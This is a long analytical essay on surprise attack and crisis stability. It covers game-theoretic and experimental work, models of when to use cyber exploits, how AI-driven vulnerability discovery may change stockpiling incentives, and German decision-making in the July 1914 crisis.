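His main example is a warning system. Operators can mistake attacking aircraft for seagulls and do nothing, or mistake seagulls for attacking aircraft and start a war. For a given budget, they can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. A government that becomes more afraid of an attack will sensibly tell its operators to act on weaker evidence. This makes an attack by mistake more likely, even though the government has not decided to attack.

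Suppose a radar trace is ten times as likely to appear on a night when the other side is attacking as on one when it is not. In quiet times, when the chance of attack on any night is 1 in 100, the trace raises it to about 9 per cent, and a state with a critical risk of 1 in 2 ignores the trace. In a crisis, when the chance is 1 in 10, the same trace raises it to 53 per cent, and the state launches its aircraft. The holder of the radar flaw, with a critical risk of 1 in 6, would launch on that trace even if the chance of attack beforehand were only 2 per cent. Ellsberg warned that when one side's retaliatory force is very vulnerable, the other could think it rational to strike on the sort of ambiguous evidence that any warning system occasionally produces.

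The rival notices that the side with the advantage has become more likely to act on a false alarm, so it lowers its own standard of evidence for striking. Schelling showed that if a small rise in one side's false-alarm rate raises the other's, and this in turn raises the first side's rate by more than the original rise, both rates keep climbing. Otherwise they settle, but at a level that leaves both sides worse off than if they had agreed to be slower to act on alarms. If the two sides are equally likely to attack deliberately, and both value surprise less than peace, both would do better with no warning systems at all.

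Schelling allows that a rival's better warning may instead make a state more careful, because mistakenly attacking a rival that is harder to surprise has worse consequences. But a third state can increase the danger. He credits Arthur Lee Burns, of the Australian National University, with the idea that a mischievous third party could start a war between two others through an act that neither could trace to its source.

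### When the two sides see different things

Schelling's calculating players all work from the same known numbers, but governments in a crisis are unlikely to share such information. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of ignorance. Mistrust is uncertainty about an adversary's aims or strength. Misperception is misreading what the adversary did, as when Sparta mistook a junior Athenian commander's act for Athenian policy. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about how the adversary has interpreted one's own behaviour.

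Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, show that a very small amount of such ignorance can bring back the spiral that Schelling failed to find. In their model, two groups choose in each period whether to stay peaceful or attack. If both stay peaceful, they get the benefits of peace and play again. Any attack starts a conflict with fixed payoffs. Each group may have a predatory motive, which is its gain from attacking an opponent that would have stayed peaceful, and a pre-emptive motive, which is how much better it does by fighting from the start than by letting the opponent surprise it.

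When both groups know exactly what peace is worth, only the predatory motive matters, so peace can last as long as neither would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. If each group instead has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of that value, the pre-emptive motive (attacking for fear of being attacked) matters too. This remains true even as the errors shrink almost to zero.

When a group's estimate is right at the point where it would switch from peace to attack, it knows that its opponent's estimate could easily be slightly lower, so it can't rule out that the opponent will attack. It therefore needs a margin of safety before it chooses peace. Its opponent needs one too, partly because it knows about the first group's, and each margin makes the other larger.

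With Schelling's payoffs, peace requires the two sides' critical risks to add up to more than 100 per cent. If g and l are 0.4 for both states, each has a critical risk of 60 per cent, and peace holds easily. If a flaw raises one state's gain from surprise to 0.9, its critical risk falls to 20 per cent. The total is then 80 per cent and peace fails, even though neither government is irrational and each has only the slightest doubt about what the other sees. In Schelling's own game, the same two states would have stayed at peace unless the state with the advantage put the chance of an irrational attack above 20 per cent.

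Chassang and Padro i Miquel find, however, that unequal strength can make peace easier to keep when the two sides have some doubt about each other. If one side is overwhelmingly stronger, striking first hardly changes the result, so neither has much reason to pre-empt. The weaker side still needs enough weapons to deter an unprovoked attack.

They also find that weapons which hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than the attacker can make peace harder to keep, even if both sides have them. A lead in tanks that would decide a war no matter who started it counts as overwhelming strength. The radar flaw helps only the side that attacks while the screens are blank, so it is much closer to the kind of advantage that makes peace harder to keep.

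### Whether crises are as unstable as this suggests

The players in these models can only strike or wait. A government in a real crisis can also offer a concession or back down, and it may prefer even a humiliating retreat to nuclear war. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) studied games in which both sides have a first-strike advantage yet no crisis ends in a first strike, and he identified four general conditions that guarantee this outcome. He concluded that strategists had focused too narrowly on first-strike advantages, because stability depends on how several factors interact.

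Powell was writing about states that would suffer terrible retaliation however well their first strike went. His result is less reassuring when a state could disarm its rival completely, or when its rival has no nuclear weapons, because that state has less to fear from striking first.

A state may also want its opponent to be afraid. Wagner (1991), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Counterforce Strategies, and the Incentive to Strike First*, modelled Cold War plans to attack the other side's nuclear weapons. In his models, such plans are meant to persuade the opponent that the state might strike as a last resort, rather than to make a strike safe. He found that this could be rational. On this view, a state with a temporary advantage might let its rival see it to strengthen its bargaining position, accepting some added risk of a pre-emptive attack.

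Other work on the same problem puts less weight on calculation. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) wrote short stories in which a national leader plausibly came to order a nuclear first strike. He drew on history, fiction, war games and talks with people who planned nuclear operations, and compared the results with research on common errors of judgement. In most of the stories, the leader acted out of desperation and fatalism, having become convinced that total war was coming anyway or that the enemy was almost certain to strike first.

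Davis also described how a leader might judge the "cost of going second", which is close to Schelling's loss from being surprised. Under stress, people tend to dwell on the worst case. If the leader in the radar example believes that a surprise attack would mean a loss of 1 instead of 0.5, the critical risk falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 3, even though the forces are the same. Davis could not test his stories against real nuclear wars, and he noted that most political leaders care enormously about avoiding the destruction of even a small part of their country. He was hopeful about the average leader, but much less so about one in a nuclear crisis.

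### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters have built games in which nobody gains by attacking, so only spite or fear could lead a player to attack. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, gave each of two strangers 1,500 yen and a button on a computer screen that they could press at any time during 60 seconds. The first to press paid 100 yen, made the other lose 1,000 yen and disabled the other's button. If neither pressed, both kept all their money.

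When both players in a pair had a working button, almost half of the players pressed it to attack. When only one player had a working button, and so could not be attacked, 1 out of 26 pressed it. The attacks when both could attack therefore came almost entirely from fear of being attacked.

Simunovic's thesis on these experiments, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, describes the attackers as having no reasonable expectation that the other player wanted to attack. The payoffs suggest that attacking was more reasonable than this implies. If the two players are equally quick, a player who cares only about money earns more on average by pressing when the chance that the other will press is above about 18 per cent. Fear led almost half of the players to press, which made pressing the better choice for such a player.

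*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports a repeat of the experiment with 176 students at Hokkaido University and a milder threat. Each player had 1,000 yen, and the attacker again paid 100 yen but took away only 500 from the other player. By the same reckoning, pressing earned more than waiting only if the other player was more than about 33 per cent likely to press. This time 19 per cent of the students pressed, so they would have earned more on average by waiting. The experimenters sorted the students into groups by their taste in paintings, and the students attacked members of their own group exactly as often as members of the other group.

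Under Schelling's condition, one would expect attacks to fall when surprise does less harm, as they did. But the response was partial, whereas calculating players with the same view of the danger would all have pressed or all have waited. *Preemptive Strikes* reports further experiments in which players attacked more often when the risk of attack was higher, partly because they felt less hopeful. Their behavior resembles that of the nervous householder more than the calculating one.

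In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), pairs of players earned money over many rounds, and in any round either player could "deactivate" the other. A deactivated player lost all past earnings and most future ones, and could no longer strike back. The experiment found no pure nastiness, but players strongly feared it in their partners. Up to 80 per cent of players struck, although trust between partners could reduce this share considerably.

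In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) added weapons to this game, which brings it closer to the case of a temporary lead. They paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first twelve, a player earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars and could buy one "rocket" for a dollar. A strike cost 1.50 dollars and worked only for the player with more rockets. If the two had the same number, a strike destroyed both. A player who cared only about money, and expected the same of the other, would never buy a rocket or strike.

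| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Both start with no rockets and can see each other's | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Neither can see the other's rockets | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| One starts half a rocket ahead, and the two can also trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

In the basic version, players struck only when they were ahead. In 17 pairs, one player took the lead at some point. The leader struck immediately in nine of these pairs and later in four, and only four pairs stayed at peace. A one-rocket lead could disappear in the next round if the other player bought a rocket and the leader did not.

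The version with the head start is even closer to the quarrel over the strait. Nine of the 30 favoured players struck in the first round. In four pairs, the favoured player neither struck nor bought a rocket at the start, and the weaker player overtook and destroyed the favoured one. Fifteen of the 21 strikes came when the gap was only half a rocket. Seven of the nine pairs that stayed at peace had a gap of at least one and a half rockets, too large for one purchase to reverse.

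This fits the idea that a lead is most dangerous when it may soon vanish. But the players chose how many rockets to buy, so the pairs with wide gaps may also have been less frightened. Fear was probably not the only motive, because a player who struck early no longer had to pay for more rockets.

The low number of strikes when rockets were hidden is weak evidence that secrecy keeps the peace, because players did not know when they were ahead. One player was ahead in 16 of those pairs, and none of them struck. In the radar example, the holder knows exactly what it has and only the rival does not, so the holder would be much more tempted to strike. Rockets in this game also never wore out, and a player who could see that they had more of them knew that a strike would work.

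## When to use a weapon that may stop working

Unlike the rockets in the laboratory game, a software flaw stops being useful over time, and its holder may not notice when it does. In the quarrel over the strait, the neighbour's engineers could find and repair the radar flaw any day without suspecting that anyone planned to use it. So even a holder who doesn't fear an attack has to decide whether today's dispute is important enough to justify using up the flaw.

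A *zero-day* is a software flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has had no days to fix. An *exploit* is a means of taking advantage of a flaw, and governments stockpile exploits for zero-days. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) adapts Axelrod's earlier work on surprise to calculate when the holder of an exploit should use it.

### The value of an exploit

The model divides time into periods, such as years. The *stakes*, s, are what the holder could gain by using the exploit that year, which is a lot in a war and very little in a quiet year. The holder knows this year's stakes and how likely each level is in future years, but not when the important years will come. It picks a *threshold*, T, and uses the exploit in any year when the stakes are at least T.

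Two probabilities describe the exploit. *Persistence*, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder leaves it alone. *Stealth*, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder uses it now. The discount, w, is the weight the holder puts on next year's gains, like d in the bargaining model. If G(T) is the average gain when the holder uses the exploit, then the value of owning it is

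V = Pr(s ≥ T)[G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)]wPV.

The first half covers years when the stakes reach the threshold. The holder takes the gain and keeps a chance, S, of having the exploit next year as well. The second half covers years when it waits and gains nothing except the chance, P, that the exploit survives. V appears on both sides because an exploit that survives will be worth as much next year as it is now. Solving for V gives

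V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)].

Suppose the roll of a fair die sets the stakes each year, w is 0.9, and the exploit never survives use, so S = 0. With a threshold of 4, the stakes are high enough to use the exploit in half of all years, and using it gains 5 on average. If persistence is 0.9, the exploit is worth 2.5/0.595, or 4.20. The table gives the value for every threshold.

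| Use the exploit at stakes of | Value if persistence is 0.9 | Value if persistence is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 2 or more | 3.85 | 3.60 |
| 3 or more | 4.11 | 3.53 |
| 4 or more | 4.20 | 3.23 |
| 5 or more | 3.99 | 2.62 |
| 6 | 3.08 | 1.60 |

The holder of an exploit should use it when today's stakes exceed what the exploit would be worth if the holder waited. For the longer-lasting exploit, that value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 4.20, or about 3.4, so its holder should wait until the stakes are at least 4. For the other exploit, the value is only about 1.6, so its holder should use it when the stakes are 2 or more. That means a five-in-six chance of using it in the first year, quite possibly over something trivial. If persistence is below about 0.32, the holder should use the exploit at once, whatever the stakes.

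Stealth, by contrast, makes the holder less patient. With persistence at 0.8, Axelrod and Iliev find that the best threshold falls from 3 to 1 as stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.7, because the holder gives up less by using the exploit. They suggest this is one reason China's army spies on foreign companies every day instead of saving its tools for a crisis. Watchful targets often discover the spying, but a few have taken several years to notice it.

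Using a die roll to represent the stakes also makes important events too common. Axelrod and Iliev point out that in international affairs the few largest events matter far more than typical ones, and they suggest stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead. With persistence at 0.5, the holder should then wait for an 8, the equivalent of rolling a 4, whereas a roll of 2 was enough before. With persistence at 0.9, it should wait for a 16. Rapid decay still lowers the threshold, but a government that expects a major war some day has a reason not to use even a perishable exploit in small disputes. A state that sees only minor attacks in quiet years may therefore underestimate what its rivals have in reserve.

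### Estimating persistence and stealth

The evidence available to Axelrod and Iliev suggested that many exploits remain usable for a long time. Over three years, independent researchers rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of the hundreds of flaws already found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, which puts persistence close to 1. Attacks that relied on zero-days lasted 312 days on average, so stealth could be high too. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* explains why an exploit may still work after it is used. The victim has to detect the attack, find the flaw, take the weapon apart and write a repair, and meanwhile the attacker can use the exploit again on the same target or on others.

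Smeets, in *A Matter of Time*, argues that the life of a cyberweapon depends on the type of flaw, the means of access, the damaging code it carries, the attacker and the defender. The same exploit may last a week against a bank that updates its computers every night and years against a water company that never does. Smeets concludes that the short life of cyberweapons favours great powers and may explain why states use them so much less than spying tools.

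Axelrod and Iliev apply the same reasoning to an economic weapon. In September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, China stopped exporting rare earths, which factories need to make electronics and cars. China supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. In the model's terms, China had a weapon with high persistence and low stealth, and Axelrod and Iliev think it should have waited for a more important dispute. They probably underestimated the weapon's stealth, because when China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, some foreign carmakers had to stop production lines for lack of magnets.

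### Use it now or never

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that nobody can measure the stakes, and that quarrelling politicians treat every dispute as high-stakes. They add that tomorrow's stakes depend on today's, unlike successive rolls of a die. They also want the model to account explicitly for the harm from getting caught, citing the damage to relations between Germany and the United States after the alleged bugging of Chancellor Merkel's phone.

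In this version, the holder chooses a date to start, then gains in every period while the operation stays hidden and loses in every period after the target exposes it. If the gains and losses stay the same or change at a steady rate, the holder should start immediately or never. The operation will not become more attractive later, so waiting only adds the risk that the exploit stops working.

Suppose the holder in the strait example could tap its neighbour's military telephones. The tap is worth 3 a year while it is hidden, exposure loses the holder 2 a year from then on, and w is again 0.9. If stealth is 0.9, the tap is worth about 6.3 in total, and the holder should install it today. If stealth is 0.5, it is worth about −10.9, and the holder should not install it. The break-even point is a stealth of about 0.83. Persistence does not affect this choice, though it largely determines the choice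 in the die example.

Paulson and Griffin's model suits a steady rivalry, in which next year will look like this one. Axelrod and Iliev agree that when the stakes never change, the holder should use the exploit as soon and as long as it can. Their own model suits rivalries in which the stakes may rise, because the holder then has a reason to wait and the exploit's persistence matters.

Paulson and Griffin also let the gain rise or fall at random, and simulated this 10,000 times over ten periods. The best date was usually the last one when the gain moved in small steps, and usually near the start when the steps were ten times larger. This is weak guidance for a government, because they picked the best date in each run after seeing the whole run. With figures chosen to resemble Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, larger steps instead made immediate use the best choice less often.

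### Whether to reveal a secret weapon

A holder might also benefit from an exploit without using it, by letting the rival know that it exists. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), Green and Long compare secret weapons with the device in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, which will destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks the Soviet Union. The device deters nobody because the Soviets have not told anyone about it. Unlike a tank, an exploit for a radar flaw may stop working once the rival has seen it, and the rival will probably not believe in the flaw without proof.

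The United States faced this choice in the 1960s, when its navy tracked Soviet missile submarines very successfully. American leaders kept this secret because they feared that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually revealed it to the Soviets, and the navy needed years to recover even part of its tracking ability.

Green and Long advise governments to ask how easily they could replace a capability and how easily the adversary could counter it. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a programme in the early 1980s, CANOPY WING, to interfere with Soviet military command, including the control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could have repaired the weaknesses fairly cheaply, so secrecy was the obvious choice. But in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had been listening to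 Soviet air-defence radio. The Americans had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long find that states in long peacetime rivalries are more likely to reveal a capability if their other capabilities could duplicate it, or if the adversary may struggle to counter it.

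Sometimes a state can reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long think that the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, giving Soviet spies enough accurate information to convince them that the aircraft were a real threat, while misleading them about the design. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this approach and objects to extreme secrecy on military grounds as well, because crews who never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions may find that it fails when they need it.

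The radar flaw is hard for its holder to replace and easy for the neighbour to repair, so the holder should keep it secret. But the neighbour will not make concessions over a weakness it does not know about, so the holder cannot gain anything from the flaw by bargaining. If the flaw is also losing its value, the holder can only use it or let it go to waste.

### Why crises shorten the wait

In a crisis the stakes rise and persistence is likely to fall, because a frightened government disconnects networks, changes passwords and installs updates it had put off. If an alert cuts the radar flaw's persistence from 0.9 to 0.3, the threshold in the die example drops from 4 to 1 as the stakes reach 5 or 6.

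*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) argues that cyberweapons are calming in ordinary times and dangerous in acute crises. Healey and Jervis accept that no state has yet answered another's cyberattack with conventional force. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes that might have killed 150 people and approved an attack on Iranian computers instead, and Iran did not respond violently. But once leaders expect war anyway, they may have to choose between using these short-lived weapons and losing them. Healey and Jervis quote a report, co-written by the former Pentagon official Jim Miller, which warns that each side may strike early in case the other is about to repair its weaknesses.

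The targets are tempting because modern forces rely on networks. Jacquelyn Schneider's *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), a report for the think tank CNAS, compares old and upgraded versions of the same Soviet-designed air-defence missile. The manufacturer claimed that digital equipment raised its chance of hitting a target from 50 per cent to between 72 and 99 per cent. The old version was hard to hack because it had little software and few connections. The upgraded one can be attacked through its network, and crews who train only on automated displays may not notice when someone is deceiving them.

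Schneider finds that both sides have a reason to strike first. The weaker state cannot win unless it cripples the stronger one's networks at the start. The stronger state knows this and cannot fight well without its networks, so it is tempted to destroy the weaker state's means of attack first. In terms of the models of surprise attack, dependence on a vulnerable network raises both the weaker side's gain from surprise and the stronger side's loss from being surprised. Schneider thought in 2016 that few if any states depended fully on their networks, and that the most stable forces were those that could still fight with their networks down.

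Healey and Jervis cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who doubts the value of a first cyber strike and asks what happens after it. Hackers do not occupy territory, and the victim can restore its systems and hit back with ordinary weapons. A cyberattack alone would seldom bring a lasting gain, so it is dangerous mostly when used to open the way for something else, such as a landing across the strait.

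### What AI changes

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a group of large American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive use, under the name Project Glasswing. The model could find software flaws and write working exploits with little human help. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how fast this ability had grown. For most of 2025, reports credited AI with finding single- or double-digit numbers of flaws. A model released in February 2026 found more than 500, and Mythos found thousands.

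AI that finds software flaws should shorten the life of every secret exploit. Axelrod and Iliev had already worked out what happens when more people search for flaws, though the cause then was a growing market for exploits. Persistence falls, which lowers the threshold for use, so holders use their exploits sooner. *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, a forum post from the weeks after the Mythos announcement, asked whether governments would now rush to use what they had. It also gave reasons for doubt, including that AI might not find the same flaws as the best human experts, and that holders who expected to get such tools themselves might care less about their old stock.

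Lohn (2025) argues in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that exploits will stop working sooner if AI speeds up the discovery and repair of vulnerabilities. But if attackers can make new exploits when they need them, they have no reason to maintain a stockpile and will feel less pressure in a crisis to use the ones they have before they stop working.

To include replacements in the die example, suppose a holder who loses an exploit, through use or repair, has some chance of finding a new one by the next year. The table keeps w at 0.9 and assumes no exploit survives use.

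| Persistence of each exploit | Chance of finding a replacement | Best rule | Chance of having a working exploit next year after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | Use at 4 or more | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0 | Use at 2 or more | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Use at any stakes | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Use at any stakes | 95% |

When exploits are easy to replace, small attacks become more common, because the holder loses little by using one. Easy replacement also removes most of the pressure to strike first in a serious crisis. If a government can't replace its exploit, spending another period negotiating carries a 50 per cent chance of losing it. With a 90 per cent chance of finding a replacement, the risk of ending up without an exploit falls to 5 per cent. AI can therefore make cyberattacks more frequent and crises less urgent, provided that replacements keep coming.

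The evidence from 2026 is clearest on the discovery of flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared firms in Project Glasswing with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds from 1.4 per cent, but the number exploited did not change.

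A rush to use old stock should have raised that number, so there had probably been no large-scale rush. The data give little evidence of whether the stockpiles shrank. If a defender repairs a flaw that a foreign agency was saving, the public record shows only one more unexploited flaw. The records also omit attacks that nobody has noticed. Figures from before Mythos show no surge either. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), written for Google's threat-intelligence group, counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, against 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023.

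Repair has lagged behind discovery in many places. According to Mosk, Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of which they had not yet disclosed. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) describes a growing backlog, because human developers still have to check each report and release a stable fix. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* likewise finds that the new models have not sped up repair. Mosk's result concerns some of the world's richest software companies, and covers the release of fixes but not whether customers installed them. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a forum analysis, predicts that AI will favour defenders in the long run, but that 2026 and 2027 will be rough because fixes reach users slowly. An exploit for a neglected power station or an old radar may therefore keep working far longer than one for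 a new web browser.

Attackers have become faster too. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) uses public data on 3,549 exploits and finds that in 2025 at least half of the exploited flaws came under attack no later than the day of disclosure. The median delay of zero partly reflects rounding to whole days, but the downward trend is robust. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (May 2026) reported the first confirmed case of its kind. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a mass scale, but mistakes in their code probably interfered, and the software's maker fixed the flaw after Google reported it. Making exploits easier to build does not increase an attacker's power in proportion, however. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that attackers exploited a flaw in 20 per cent of breaches and abused passwords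 or other credentials in 22 per cent.

The pressure to use exploits early is therefore likely to be uneven. Mosk finds that Glasswing firms removed far more flaws from their software than the Chinese firms did from theirs, and Russian firms could not get the model either. If a Chinese or Russian agency held exploits for American software, their persistence would fall, and the agency's weaker models would make it slower to find replacements. It would be near the second row of the table, where an agency loses the most by waiting. An American agency with exploits for Chinese software would be much nearer the last row, or even better off. The gap would narrow as other models caught up, and Aspen Digital notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were already getting close to matching Anthropic's.

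## The July Crisis of 1914

In the summer of 1914, Germany's generals thought they held two advantages that would not last. Their army could still match those of Russia and France combined, but they expected this to end around 1917, when Russia would finish a large programme of rearmament and railway building. They could also get their troops to the frontier faster than Russia could, but this lead would shrink with every day that Russia prepared. The first advantage gave Germany a reason to risk war that year, and the second left its government only a few days to decide once the crisis became serious.

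The crisis began on 28 June, when a Bosnian Serb shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, in Sarajevo. The Austrian government blamed Serbia and decided to crush it. Russia saw itself as Serbia's protector. Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary, and France with Russia. Britain had looser ties to France and Russia, and the three made up the Entente. In early July Kaiser Wilhelm II and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, promised to stand by Austria even if Russia intervened. Austria sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war five days later.

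### The lead that would run out by 1917

Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent and its officer corps by 29 per cent over four years, according to *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (Van Evera, 1984). It was also building railways in Poland that would bring its troops to the German border sooner. The railways particularly worried German leaders because their war plan depended on Russian troops arriving slowly.

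Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, had wanted an early war for some time. On 8 December 1912 the Kaiser, angered by a British warning, summoned his military chiefs to a meeting. Müller, the head of the Kaiser's naval cabinet, described it in a diary entry, *The "War Council"* (Müller 1912). Moltke thought that war was unavoidable and that it should come "the sooner, the better". Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the navy office, wanted to put it off because the fleet was not ready. Müller noted with some irritation that Moltke had not proposed an ultimatum to Russia or France, and that the meeting had "almost no results".

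Fritz Fischer, whose books of the 1960s blamed Germany for the war, treated this meeting as the decision to start one. Almost all historians have since dropped that view, according to *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), and in 1988 Fischer denied ever having held it. Marc Trachtenberg, whose essay the other contributors debate, went back to Fischer's documents. Six days after the meeting, Bethmann wrote in a memorandum that the army's and navy's proposals for new armaments looked "entirely unfeasible", and he forbade any press campaign for them. Fischer had cited this memorandum as proof that the chancellor wanted to prepare the nation for a great war.

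Moltke tried again in 1914. According to an e-book from LZT Thüringen, a German civic-education agency, he raised the matter with the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, as they drove from Potsdam to Berlin on 20 May. Jagow wrote after the war that Moltke expected Russia to finish arming in two or three years and did not know how Germany could cope after that. Moltke saw no alternative to a preventive war and asked Jagow to steer German policy towards one soon. *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, contrasts Moltke's view of preventive war with that of the political leaders and the Kaiser. Lambi writes in *Epilogue* that the army as a whole saw the crisis as the opportunity for the preventive war it had advocated since 1912. The army's staff thought that the Russians lacked confidence, that a change in the length of military service had weakened the French,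 and that German howitzers were better than those of either country.

Jagow's own position was more ambiguous. On 18 July he wrote to the German ambassador in London that Russia would be ready to fight in a few years and would then crush Germany by weight of numbers. He added that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shirk the conflict if it came. Fischer read the letter as an argument for fighting Russia now. Trachtenberg points out that Jagow instead concluded that an unready Russia would probably stay out of a war between Austria and Serbia. Both ideas are in the letter, and both assume that Russia was temporarily weak. A temporary advantage can tempt a government to bully its rival as well as to attack it, and the bullying may start the war.

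Bethmann seems to have thought along similar lines. On 7 July he called Russia a growing nightmare, and he had wondered aloud whether to plant trees on his estate near Berlin, since the Russians would be there in a few years anyway. Van Evera quotes him on 8 July considering two outcomes, a war that Germany had a prospect of winning or a crisis that might split the Entente. He thought a quarrel in the east offered the best chance, because Austria would certainly fight in one but might stay out of a quarrel over colonies. In February 1918 he conceded that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", driven by the generals' claim that Germany could still fight without defeat in 1914 but not two years later.

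Bethmann made that admission late in the war, and he had an interest in shifting the blame to the generals. Some historians, including Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte, deny that he was thinking of preventive war at all. Bethmann also dreaded a European war, which he thought would overthrow everything that existed. But his remarks of July 1914 fit the admission. Trachtenberg, who disputes much of the case against Germany, also accepts that the preventive motive was important.

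The shrinking lead was partly Germany's own doing. In 1914 Germany was spending about 3.5 per cent of its national income on its armed forces. The historian Niall Ferguson argues that it could have afforded more but its political institutions prevented it from doing so. On this view Germany resembled the states in Powell's theory that fight because they find it too hard to keep up. If the generals were right about 1917, the fall in Germany's chance of winning was also large enough to meet the condition for attack in the bargaining models.

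Scholars disagree about whether German leaders were right to fear Russia's rearmament. Stephen Schuker, one of Trachtenberg's critics, objects that they had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. Jervis replies that their fears do not look unreasonable. On Fearon's argument, Schuker's objection is less damaging than it seems, because Germany only had to expect that a stronger Russia would get its way in the Balkans and elsewhere.

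### The mobilisation timetable

In peacetime, each continental power kept only part of its army in uniform. To mobilise, it called up its reservists, equipped them and sent them to the frontier by train, which multiplied the army's strength within about two weeks. A government that mobilised first would briefly have far more men at the border than its neighbour.

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once. Its plan, which Alfred von Schlieffen devised as chief of the general staff and Moltke revised, was to send most of the army west through Belgium and Luxembourg, defeat France, and then move the troops back across Germany to meet the Russians. Until then, only a small force would guard the east. The plan could work only while Russia was still assembling its army. If Russia finished first, Germany would have to divide its troops between the two fronts and could not hope to win quickly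 on either. France was the first target because its army was closer and could threaten Germany's industrial regions sooner, and because Moltke thought an offensive against Russia would be "an interminable affair".

Other governments could mobilise and then wait, but Germany had no plan for doing so. Special units of its standing army were to enter Belgium and Luxembourg as soon as mobilisation began, long before the reservists were in place.

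The German army's most urgent objective was Liège, a Belgian fortress town whose railway junction, bridges and tunnels the invading armies needed intact. Moltke wrote before the war that the advance through Belgium would hardly be possible without it. He planned to seize it by surprise, before the Belgians could fortify the gaps between its forts. Since Belgium would reinforce the town as part of its own mobilisation, the Germans had to strike within days of starting theirs. According to Van Evera, the planners kept this secret from Bethmann, Tirpitz and possibly even the Kaiser. Bethmann, the chancellor, therefore went through the crisis without knowing how soon after mobilisation his army would have to attack a neutral country.

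When Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, wanted to mobilise against Austria alone, his generals told him that they had no plan for it. They said that improvising one would throw the railways into confusion and make it much harder to mobilise against Germany afterwards. The Russian general staff may have exaggerated the difficulty. It expected Germany to join any war between Austria and Russia, so it did not much want an option that would leave the German frontier uncovered.

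### What a day's delay seemed to cost

By the end of July, ministers and generals were counting in days or hours. Van Evera collected what they thought a delay would mean.

| Who | What he feared if his side was late |
|---|---|
| Conrad, Austrian chief of staff | Russia would strike while Austrian troops were still assembling in Galicia, the province on the Russian border |
| Joffre, French chief of staff | France would lose 10 to 12 miles of territory for each day's delay |
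| Krivoshein, Russian minister of agriculture | "Certain catastrophe" |
| Bethmann Hollweg, German chancellor | Russia could overrun East and West Prussia, and perhaps Posen and Silesia |
| Moltke, German chief of staff | Belgium would have time to defend Liège, which the whole advance in the west required |
| Falkenhayn, Prussian war minister | Little, because Germany could start two or three days after Russia and still finish first |

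Such fears create pressure to go first only if one side can get ahead without the other noticing. French and Russian leaders believed that Germany could quietly call up many of its reservists by personal letter. In 1912 the Russians had been horrified to learn that Austria had mobilised in Galicia without Russian intelligence detecting it. Sazonov also thought that Russia could mobilise in secret. He learned he was wrong when the German ambassador brought to his ministry one of the red posters that called up Russian reservists.

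Governments usually detected an opponent's preparations within 6 to 18 hours and responded within a day or two. Van Evera estimates that a state could gain at most two to four days by mobilising before a rival that was about to do the same. If Joffre's rate was right, that lead was worth between 20 and 48 miles of French soil, a significant gain but hardly the ruin that Krivoshein foresaw.

### From 28 July to 4 August

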